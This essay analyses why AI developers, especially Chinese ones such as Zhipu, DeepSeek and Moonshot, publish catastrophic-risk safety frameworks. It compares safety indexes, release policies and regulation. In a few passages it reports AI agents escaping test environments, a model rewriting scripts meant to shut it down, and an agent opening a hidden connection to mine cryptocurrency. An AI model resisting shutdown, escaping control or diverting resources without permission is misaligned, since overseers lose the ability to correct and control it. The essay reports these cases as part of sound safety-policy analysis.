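The earlier model was already good at finding vulnerabilities, but that had not led Zhipu to delay it. GLM-5.3 differed in its ability to exploit them, with scores more than double the earlier model's on ExploitBench and more than triple on ExploitGym. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that only trusted partners could use GLM-5.3 at first. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing its weights.

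Zhipu published the weights on 28 August. It had added systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is included when someone downloads the weights. A month later, Fasano and colleagues tested how easily people could get round the safeguards. The licence requires a safety review from firms with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. That would cover the big cloud companies, which compete with Zhipu to host its model, but not criminals. Danger apparently prompted Zhipu to act, but it didn't add much protection in two weeks.

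ByteDance's August department works mainly on data quality, so it is little evidence either way. The October team is better evidence because ByteDance said it created the team in response to growing capability, as this explanation predicts. However, a company can also give that reason to appeal to researchers it hopes to hire.

Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). That doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Moonshot gave up only 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, about a sixth, and the model it released was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

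Removing material from training suits an open-weight model better than a filter does, because a user who downloads the weights can restore the missing knowledge only by training the model on it, which takes data, skill and computing power. Moonshot thus chose a measure that still works after release, and used it in the area where its model had suddenly improved. That choice is well explained by the model getting closer to dangerous capabilities, but not by customer demand.

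Alibaba is the hardest of the four developers to assess. Without a model card for Qwen3.8-Max, outsiders can't tell whether the model was too weak to need safety measures or Alibaba neglected them.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek went furthest in its written policy. On 3 December it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes in detail. The policy is effectively a frontier safety framework, though not called one, and covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

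For each risk, DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Liu gives deception as an example, since a model that can deceive people but does not tend to is a different problem from one that deceives them unprompted. DeepSeek also considers the resources a model can use and the setting where people deploy it.

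It then compares the model with two reference points, the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and puts it in one of three tiers:

- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. After the ordinary safety assessment, DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its weights.
- L2: The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the risk comes to its red lines, apply its safeguards strictly, and consider releasing the model in stages. Its ethics committee must also approve publication of the weights.
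- L3: The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and it records that margin internally.

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk instead of using an overall ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes. The difference can be large. In this invented example, a higher score means a more dangerous capability:

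| Risk | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 66 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 52 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 61 | L3 |

The new model averages 56, well below the closed leader's 67.5, but it is rated L3 for loss of control. DeepSeek could publish the model's weights only if it showed a safety margin for that risk. It might still offer the model through its website and API, because approval for a hosted service and approval for open weights are separate decisions, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

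Every model that DeepSeek intends to publish must also go through tests in all four areas without the hosted service's filters, so that the tests measure what a downloader gets.

DeepSeek promises to screen its training data, train models to behave safely, put filters around hosted services, and protect unreleased weights from theft. When it publishes weights, it will also publish a model card, with licence and usage terms that cover the listed harms, and then monitor public reports of problems. It is unclear how such terms would fit with DeepSeek's usual, very permissive MIT licence. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

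In each model card, DeepSeek must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, list the risks it assessed, summarise the results, including those from outside evaluators, and explain why it released the model. If DeepSeek keeps to this, it will end its habit of releasing models without safety results.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the staff who evaluate safety from the staff who manage releases. That should stop release managers from evaluating the safety of their own releases, but several committee members will come from teams that want the model released.

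### What the policy leaves to judgment

DeepSeek set no numerical limits. Its experts decide which models to compare with, how to weigh conflicting test results, and how wide the safety margin must be. They must record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and how much the new model adds to the risk, by itself and together with earlier releases. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the margins for its most capable models, so an outsider could see that the committee approved a release but might be unable to check how wide the margin was.

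Some judgment is unavoidable, because nobody has a reliable number for the point at which a model becomes too helpful to a terrorist. The tiers' dependence on other companies' models is a more serious weakness. If a rival published an open-weight model that scored 70 on cyberattacks, the new model in the example, which scored 66, would move from L2 to L1. DeepSeek would then no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval for that risk, although the model would help an attacker as much as before. If all developers followed this rule, the least careful of them would set the standard for everyone. DeepSeek could notice the problem from its record of how much successive releases add up to, but not from the tiers themselves.

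A tier that depends on rank can miss a danger that several models share. V4 Pro, for example, would be L1 throughout on Concordia AI's results, yet it beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help users troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. Concordia AI cautions that a model with lower dangerous capabilities doesn't necessarily pose less risk once people are using it.

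DeepSeek's policy also complicates this explanation. It was the most elaborate of the four companies' policies, yet when DeepSeek wrote it, the company's flagship was less dangerous than Zhipu's or Moonshot's by Concordia's tests. If distance from the frontier explained the pattern, the companies with the more dangerous models would have written the more elaborate policies. DeepSeek may have been preparing for a more capable successor, which is a sensible time to write rules, but then it was responding to capabilities it expected rather than those its model already had. The policy would also have restricted DeepSeek little at first, because the strictest rules did not apply to the model it was selling.

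DeepSeek's tiers fit this explanation in one respect. They make the follower's reasoning company policy by requiring the least scrutiny for a model that trails the best open-weight model.

### Beijing, Brussels and foreign customers

Public evidence of AI risk and the prospect of Chinese regulation changed along with capability in the second half of 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems, and in November Concordia reported that V4 Pro sometimes rewrote scripts meant to shut it down. Chinese officials were following the same news, and TC260 issued its Framework 3.0 in September. Reuters reported that month that China was drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

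Framework 3.0 can't have prompted Zhipu's delay in August, though Zhipu might have known what was coming. It is more likely to have prompted DeepSeek's policy. But DeepSeek refers to a different document for its red lines, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If DeepSeek had mainly wanted to please the regulator, it would presumably have used the regulator's own framework.

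The language of DeepSeek's policy suggests European influence. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. The table below compares the two EU texts with DeepSeek's policy, as 刘, 程 and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) describes it.

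| Subject | EU texts | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Source of systemic risk | High-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | High-impact dual-use capabilities of its models |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Much lower barriers to entry for malicious actors, or much greater impact | Much lower barriers to entry for malicious actors |
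| Harmful manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personal targeting | Manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion, deception and similar means |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | People can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model |
| What matters besides capability | The model's tendencies, the tools it can reach and its deployment | The model's tendencies, the resources it can use and its deployment |
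| Test of acceptability | Risk tiers that the developer defines, with a safety margin | Tiers set by rival models, with a safety margin at the top |
| Outside oversight | Reports to the EU's AI Office, including prompt reports of serious incidents | Public model cards and internal records |

DeepSeek's definitions of manipulation and loss of control match those in the EU text almost phrase for phrase, allowing for translation, so its drafters very probably worked from that text or from something based on it. The four shared categories are much weaker evidence, because OpenAI's framework of December 2023 already tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy.

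DeepSeek departed from the Code in ways that suit the company. Like DeepSeek's L1, the Code lets a developer argue that a new model is as safe as an existing one, but generally only if the developer has no good reason to think the existing model's risks are unacceptable. L1 has no such condition, so if GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks, it sets DeepSeek's limit however weak GLM-5.3's safeguards are.

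The EU had some leverage because its rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, twelve days before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers, but a company can follow much of the Code without signing it.

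Foreign customers could also have passed the same pressure on to DeepSeek. A European bank that builds on DeepSeek's weights needs documents for its own compliance department, and a policy that uses the EU's vocabulary is easier to explain to that department. But ChinaTechNews points out that firms under the AI Act might still have to test downloaded weights themselves, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and does not commit to publishing its full margins. If these customers were the reason for the policy, their demand came from a law, as may also have been true of the V4 Pro assessment.

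The effect of diplomacy is harder to assess. Lee reports that at their September summit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for discussing incidents. A government that expects questions about its companies' models would like those companies to have a policy it can cite, and state investors held a sizeable part of DeepSeek's second funding round. But nobody has produced evidence that officials asked for such a policy, and neither government agreed to slow anything down.

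Distance from the frontier would also explain why DeepSeek's policy resembles the EU text, since a follower would likely borrow other people's work and a definition is quick to copy. Borrowing explains how DeepSeek could produce a respectable policy. But the EU text had been available for 17 months, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks for about three years, so borrowing doesn't explain why DeepSeek waited until December 2026.

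### The frameworks of 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first frameworks when their models were much weaker than those Chinese companies later released without one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 35.7% in Anthropic's March 2024 comparison, and DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1 in January 2025. If reaching a certain capability were enough to make a company write a framework, DeepSeek should have had one by the time it released R1, but it didn't have one until nearly 23 months later.

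The American companies did not think their models of 2023 could cause a catastrophe, either. Anthropic classed its own as not yet dangerous enough for strict safeguards, and promised stricter ones for a future model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. That baseline is quite different from DeepSeek's, which can rise whenever a competitor releases a new model.

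Defenders of the distance explanation can answer that a developer's rank matters more than the capability of its models. In 2023 OpenAI had nobody ahead of it to discover the dangers first. By January 2025 OpenAI's more capable models had been in public use for months without an obvious disaster, so DeepSeek could fairly conclude that a slightly weaker model was safe to release.

This answer preserves part of the explanation, but Anthropic doesn't fit it well. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, its best model, Claude 2, was behind GPT-4. The companies had reported scores of 78.5% and 86.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Yet Anthropic published three months before OpenAI did. It may have expected to catch up soon, but so did DeepSeek, whose founder was openly aiming for artificial general intelligence.

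The answer also works badly for open weights. R1 was arguably the strongest open-weight reasoning model when DeepSeek released it. Under the policy of December 2026, it would probably have been L2 in at least some areas, so DeepSeek would have needed a red-line analysis, tests without filters and the committee's approval before publishing the weights. DeepSeek could learn from OpenAI about the risks of reasoning models, but not about what happens when anyone can download one and remove its refusals.

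A weaker version of the distance argument survives these objections. A company whose leaders already worry about catastrophe will start safety work early, however far it is from the frontier, but other companies will wait until their own models surprise them, as GLM-5.3 surprised Zhipu. For these other companies, how close their models are to being dangerous affects when they start, even without customer demand.

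DeepSeek may have begun testing its models for frontier risks earlier than its publications suggest. If it was doing so privately by September 2025, as the *South China Morning Post* reported, it began within about eight months of releasing R1, which is much closer to what the distance explanation predicts. Its failure to publish those evaluations would then need a separate explanation. Digitimes cites one possible explanation from Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore. She argues that American companies regularly publish risk assessments partly because these help them raise money, whereas Chinese companies, aware of how closely Beijing watches AI risks, keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence.

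## What other developers show when set beside the Chinese ones

The Chinese companies share a legal system, and until 2026 nearly all of them trailed the frontier, so only developers elsewhere can show how much either condition matters. The French company Mistral, for example, sells to businesses and publishes its weights, but it doesn't answer to a Chinese regulator.

### Nine companies and seven graders

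The widest comparison is the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators that ranged from benchmark scores to protection for whistleblowers. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. The table leaves out two of the areas, governance and information sharing.

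| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
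| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for nearly all of the gap between the American and Chinese companies. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The other three non-Chinese companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77, practically the same as the Chinese figure.

Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping future AI systems under human control. The top three companies got no better than a D+, and all the others got an F. The same three account for 114 of the 127 papers in the institute's list of research since 2023 that could help prevent extreme harm. Meta has nine and Alibaba four, while DeepSeek, Zhipu, xAI and Mistral have none. The divide therefore separates three companies from all the others, rather than American companies from Chinese ones. All three worked at the frontier and had founders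 who worried about catastrophe, so two of the four explanations predict the same divide, which limits what the comparison can show.

An F can also cover a range of scores. Zhipu's six letter grades, converted back into numbers, average about 0.57, well below its reported 0.88, so some of its Fs must represent scores above zero.

### Where the Chinese companies did better

Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C- on current harms, ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. This is roughly what one would expect if Chinese content law works, because much of this area concerns whether a model refuses improper requests and whether its developer has caused a scandal.

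Some of the difference does seem to come from the law. Researchers found that xAI's chatbot Grok created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Chinese regulators check for obscenity before launch and can suspend a service that produces it.

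But DeepSeek files under the same law and got a D-, no better than Meta. Chinese companies also get some credit automatically. Chinese law requires them to label AI-generated content, so the graders' evidence listed all three as having watermarks. The institute wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment. The C- therefore partly measures the law itself, which makes it weaker evidence of what the law achieved.

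Two of the benchmarks used in this area test ordinary misconduct and catastrophic risk separately. AIR-Bench measures the share of requests a model refuses out of 5,694 that break rules in government regulations and company policies. The other benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety, uses expert-level virology questions that specialists thought a model should refuse. The institute describes its virology figures as refusal rates but averages them as if lower were better, which makes sense only if they are the share of questions the model answered, so the table presents them that way. If they were refusal rates, DeepSeek and Mistral would have perfect safeguards and Claude the worst, which is hard to believe.

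| Model | Improper requests refused | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 93% | 84% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 99.5% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 77% | 43.9% |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.1 | 94% | 98.4% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max | 86% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40% | 100% |

Zhipu's model was the best of the eight at refusing improper requests in general, but it still answered nearly every dangerous question about viruses. This fits the regulatory explanation well, since a Chinese developer can pass its launch tests without refusing questions about pathogens. However, Gemini did no better than Qwen, and Google has a framework and tests its models for biological risk. Google had judged Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold for that risk, so it may have decided the model didn't need to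 refuse.

### Mistral

Mistral came last. It had signed the Seoul commitments to produce a safety framework but had not published one. The institute's researchers found no dangerous-capability results for Mistral Large 3, and the graders noted that the company's leaders consistently play down frontier risk.

The pattern that people attribute to China thus appears in a more extreme form at Mistral, in Paris. Mistral had no filing process to take up its safety staff's time or get its managers used to waiting for instructions, and its leaders did not work among Chinese officials or read the Chinese press. Neither Chinese regulation nor Chinese culture can therefore be a necessary cause of the gap. But we can't tell from Mistral which of the three remaining explanations is right. It sold to customers, trailed the frontier and was not founded to prevent a catastrophe, so all three predict its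 record.

Mistral had its own regulator, the European Commission. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models applied to new releases from 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission still had no power to enforce them when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral's response to the rules therefore looks like the Chinese companies' response to official guidance, which also carried no penalty, and its score doesn't prove that the European law failed.

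Mistral's score of 40% on AIR-Bench also complicates the weak form of the claim about demand. If customers reliably paid for models that refuse improper requests, we would expect Mistral to have built one. Perhaps its business customers prefer few refusals and add their own filters. Either way, some of the refusal training that looks like product alignment in Chinese models probably exists because the law requires it.

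### xAI

xAI is a test of whether a worried founder is enough. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he started the company, and xAI published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 with numerical thresholds for some dangers. The model card for Grok 4.1 reports tests of biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, and of deception.

The graders found "gaping holes" in these tests, including no data on whether the model could speed up AI research. They also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI pays outsiders to report ordinary security flaws, but not problems with how its models behave. In May 2024 it gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation, which had committed it to a positive effect on society. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) calls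 the developer SpaceXAI.

A founder's concern does not guarantee serious work, but it may still have had some effect at xAI. The company's overall score is lower than Zhipu's, but it did slightly better in risk assessment and safety frameworks, the two areas closest to catastrophic-risk work. Grok also answered fewer than half of the hazardous virology questions. The image scandal and poor governance lowered xAI's overall score.

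In this scandal, customer demand caused the harm and did nothing to prevent it. xAI's users asked Grok for the images, which often showed people who were not users. On 4 January 2026 the company responded by blaming users. Eleven days later it announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people, but journalists found that its separate app still allowed such edits.

### Meta

Meta had a very large business to defend before it trained a language model, and it was not founded to protect the world from AI. Its first AI safety framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. METR looked for nine elements in each company's policy, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and found all nine in Meta's.

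Meta's tests of Muse Spark, its 2026 flagship, were much more thorough than anything the Chinese companies had published by then. Without safeguards, the model met Meta's threshold for high chemical and biological risk, but Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Several outside firms also examined the model and finished before Meta's staff began using it widely, whereas OpenAI's outside testers finished only after wide internal use had begun.

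This is a problem for the strong form of the claim about demand, since Meta had ordinary commercial motives and no founding fear of catastrophe. It also shows that such a fear isn't necessary. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index in about half a year while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the companies' origins can't explain these changes because they stayed the same.

California law may explain some of Meta's improvement. Since January 2026, the state has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Meta published its first framework before that law and its report on Muse Spark after it. Meta also used to publish the weights of its Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark's private. Its legal duties and its way of releasing models therefore changed at about the same time as its safety work,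 and an outsider can't easily tell what contributed most to the improvement.

### A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is Chinese, like Zhipu and DeepSeek, but it has state backing, so it doesn't depend on selling models. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers called this a significant step forward for China but judged Chinese work on risk evaluation much less mature than British and American work.

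The framework sets out how to monitor and manage frontier risks. The accompanying tests cover seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the tests in five of these areas. The paper reports tests of 13 models, none of them the laboratory's own. Eight are Chinese, including models from Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot.

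The team measured how much models could help a human carry out a cyberattack by giving them exercises that required breaking into a computer and finding a hidden piece of text. The models quickly solved easy and medium exercises but failed those that required long planning, and they seldom recovered when a first attempt went wrong. The team also built 32 simulated environments to measure how far a model could get alone. In these, the model has to find a weakness and exploit it without guidance.

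More surprisingly, they found in their work on deception that when just 1 to 5% of the examples in a model's additional training data were flawed, the model became dishonest in unrelated subjects too. For comparison, China's security standard lets 4% of a training-data sample fail inspection, though its inspectors look for a different kind of flaw.

Liu and colleagues also tried remedies. One training method cut the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62%, but reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection when they picked up bad habits from their own memories and tools.

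The laboratory's reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese law or national attitudes prevent catastrophic-risk research. They fit the demand explanation better, because the laboratory has little need to please customers. However, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has state backing and has produced little safety research. The difference may be that Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's head, chose to spend money on safety.

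A developer also has more to lose from testing its own product than an outside laboratory does. If Liu's team finds that a Kimi model is dangerous, the laboratory gets a publication, while the finding embarrasses Moonshot. Bad results from Zhipu's own tests would have embarrassed Zhipu and perhaps delayed a release. The laboratory's record shows that the skills existed in China, but it is only moderate evidence of what Zhipu would have done with fewer commercial worries.

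### Naver, G42 and Cohere

In December 2025, METR counted Naver, G42 and Cohere among the 12 companies with published safety policies. Naver is a South Korean internet company, G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses. All three were well behind the frontier. Their policies show that companies without the most capable models or founders anxious about AI also write them.

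| Company | Dangers covered | Elements present, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Biological threats and cyberattacks | 9 |
| Naver | Loss of control and misuse, such as biochemical weapons | 5 |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code | 4 |

Cohere's safety framework is mostly about product alignment, which closely fits the demand explanation. A bank that buys a model has good reason to worry about insecure code and illegal discrimination, and much less reason to worry about a pandemic.

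The frameworks of G42 and Naver do address mass harm. They count against the distance explanation, and against any claim that only founders who fear catastrophe will write such documents. The simplest explanation may be that both companies had signed the Seoul commitments. But Mistral and Zhipu had also signed and published no framework, so signing was not enough. G42 also needed American export licences for its chips, which may have given it a reason to look responsible to American officials.

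Writing a framework takes far fewer resources than running the tests it describes, though. G42 gets the same nine out of nine as Anthropic on METR's list, but that doesn't mean the two do equal amounts of safety work. I think the Naver and G42 cases are good evidence that a company can publish a policy without being near the frontier, but weak evidence about anything that takes more resources.

### The leaders' weaker promises to pause

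Meanwhile, the companies with the best scores have retreated from some of their strongest commitments. The Future of Life Institute compared the older and newer wording:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Commitment by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
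| OpenAI | Release only models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold if a model got ahead of its safeguards | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical threshold | Continue development with safeguards |

Anthropic argued that strict limits on one company could be counterproductive if its competitors carried on. Suppose a careful company's next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 3% chance. If the rival takes the careful company's place when it pauses, the risk rises from 1% to 3%. If the rival was going to build its model anyway, the pause lowers the total from about 4% to 3%. The argument therefore depends on how much a pause changes what other companies do, and Anthropic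 has a financial interest in concluding that a rival would take its place.

The obvious interpretation is that competition weakens companies' founding aims. If so, the ideas explanation is better at describing how companies start than how they end up. Another sign of this is that none of the nine companies in the summer index had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helped people do dangerous work, although Anthropic had run such trials on its previous model. These trials are slow, and few customers would care if a company skipped them.

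Still, the erosion is far from complete. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training new models for safety reasons in November 2026. Anthropic also lost its Pentagon contract because it would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Meta weakened its commitments too, although it was not founded out of concern about catastrophe. Developers have mainly dropped the promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. DeepSeek's later policy also ties its strictest rules to the capability of other companies' models, so developers with very different origins now make their caution depend on their competitors.

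### The cases side by side

The table below compares the cases as of mid-2026. "Close to the frontier" is a judgement, since the gap varies by task. The last column lists the explanations that fit each case poorly. In that column, "demand" means the strong form of the claim, and "ideas" means founders' beliefs.

| Developer | Commercial pressure | Chinese content law | Founding concern with catastrophe | Close to the frontier | Published catastrophic-risk work | Explanations in trouble |
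|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Framework, tests, 46 papers | Regulation |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Framework, tests, 28 papers | Regulation |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Framework, tests, 40 papers | Regulation |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes | Framework, tests, nine papers | Demand, ideas |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Framework, patchy tests | Ideas, distance |
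| Mistral | Yes | No | No | No | Almost none | Regulation |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | No | No | Very little | None |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | No | No | Four papers | None |
| DeepSeek | Little before June 2026 | Yes | No | No | Very little | Demand |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Little | Yes | Yes, in its current head | No | Framework, tests of others' models | Regulation, distance |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | No | Partial framework | Ideas, distance |
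| G42 | Yes | No | No | No | Full framework | Demand, ideas, distance |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | No | Framework on everyday harms | None |

The top three developers and Mistral are evidence against the regulation explanation. The top three began their safety work before any law required it, and Mistral neglected that work even though it had no Chinese rules to distract it. The top three are a weaker objection to the demand explanation, which concerns only what demand pays for when nothing else pushes a company, because their founders also pushed for safety. Meta is a stronger objection because it is harder to identify what else was pushing it before California's law took effect.

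All four explanations predict what Zhipu and Alibaba did, so these two companies are among the least informative cases, even though people often cite them as evidence for the demand explanation.

Some rows also match in every condition but differ in outcome. G42 and Mistral have the same four entries, yet G42 published a full framework and Mistral published nothing. Anthropic and xAI also match, but their records are very different. Either something outside these columns must matter, or the yes-or-no entries are too crude. For example, a founder who warns about AI in interviews and a founding team that had done safety research both count as a yes.

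### Problems with the comparison

The table may need a column for whether a company publishes its weights. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral all release their flagship weights, and all score below 0.9. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst on a new tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. Publishing weights also weakens the incentive to prevent misuse. But Alibaba and xAI keep their flagships closed and score almost as badly.

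The developers also learned from each other. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AI Frontiers, and DeepSeek later took its red lines from the laboratory's framework. Meta hired three of the firms that had tested OpenAI's models. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If one village copies a custom from another, the two are not separate evidence about what causes the custom. Meta could buy tests in 2026 that few people knew how to run in 2022, so its record depends partly on earlier work by companies that did start out worried.

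Grades based on public evidence reward disclosure, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. Zhipu told the institute in a questionnaire that it has more than ten technical staff in a Safety Center, and that it logs and monitors its staff's use of its models for suspicious behaviour. Outsiders would otherwise have known little about this. The answer also supports the usual view of Chinese developers, since Zhipu described the center's job as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. Zhipu had commissioned no outside tests before releasing GLM-5.

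Disclosure can also hurt a company. Researchers at Alibaba reported that during training, an agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The company's firewall flagged the activity before the researchers noticed it. The graders praised how Alibaba handled the incident, but it still went on the company's record, while a similar incident at a company that kept quiet would not.

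The graders also have views of their own. The Future of Life Institute runs public campaigns on AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Several of the seven experts have long argued publicly for stricter control of AI. They may be right, but a panel of economists or software buyers might have weighed the same evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

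Evidence that ends on 3 June also misses most of what Chinese developers did in 2026, including Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's policy. The index leaves out Moonshot.

Even if the grades were perfectly accurate, there would be too few cases. Four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 possible combinations, and the 13 developers in the table cover only six. None is a commercial company under Chinese law whose founders set out worried about catastrophe, and none is a Chinese company that led the frontier. Those two cases would help most to distinguish the effect of regulation from the effects of founders' ideas and distance from the frontier, but neither exists yet.
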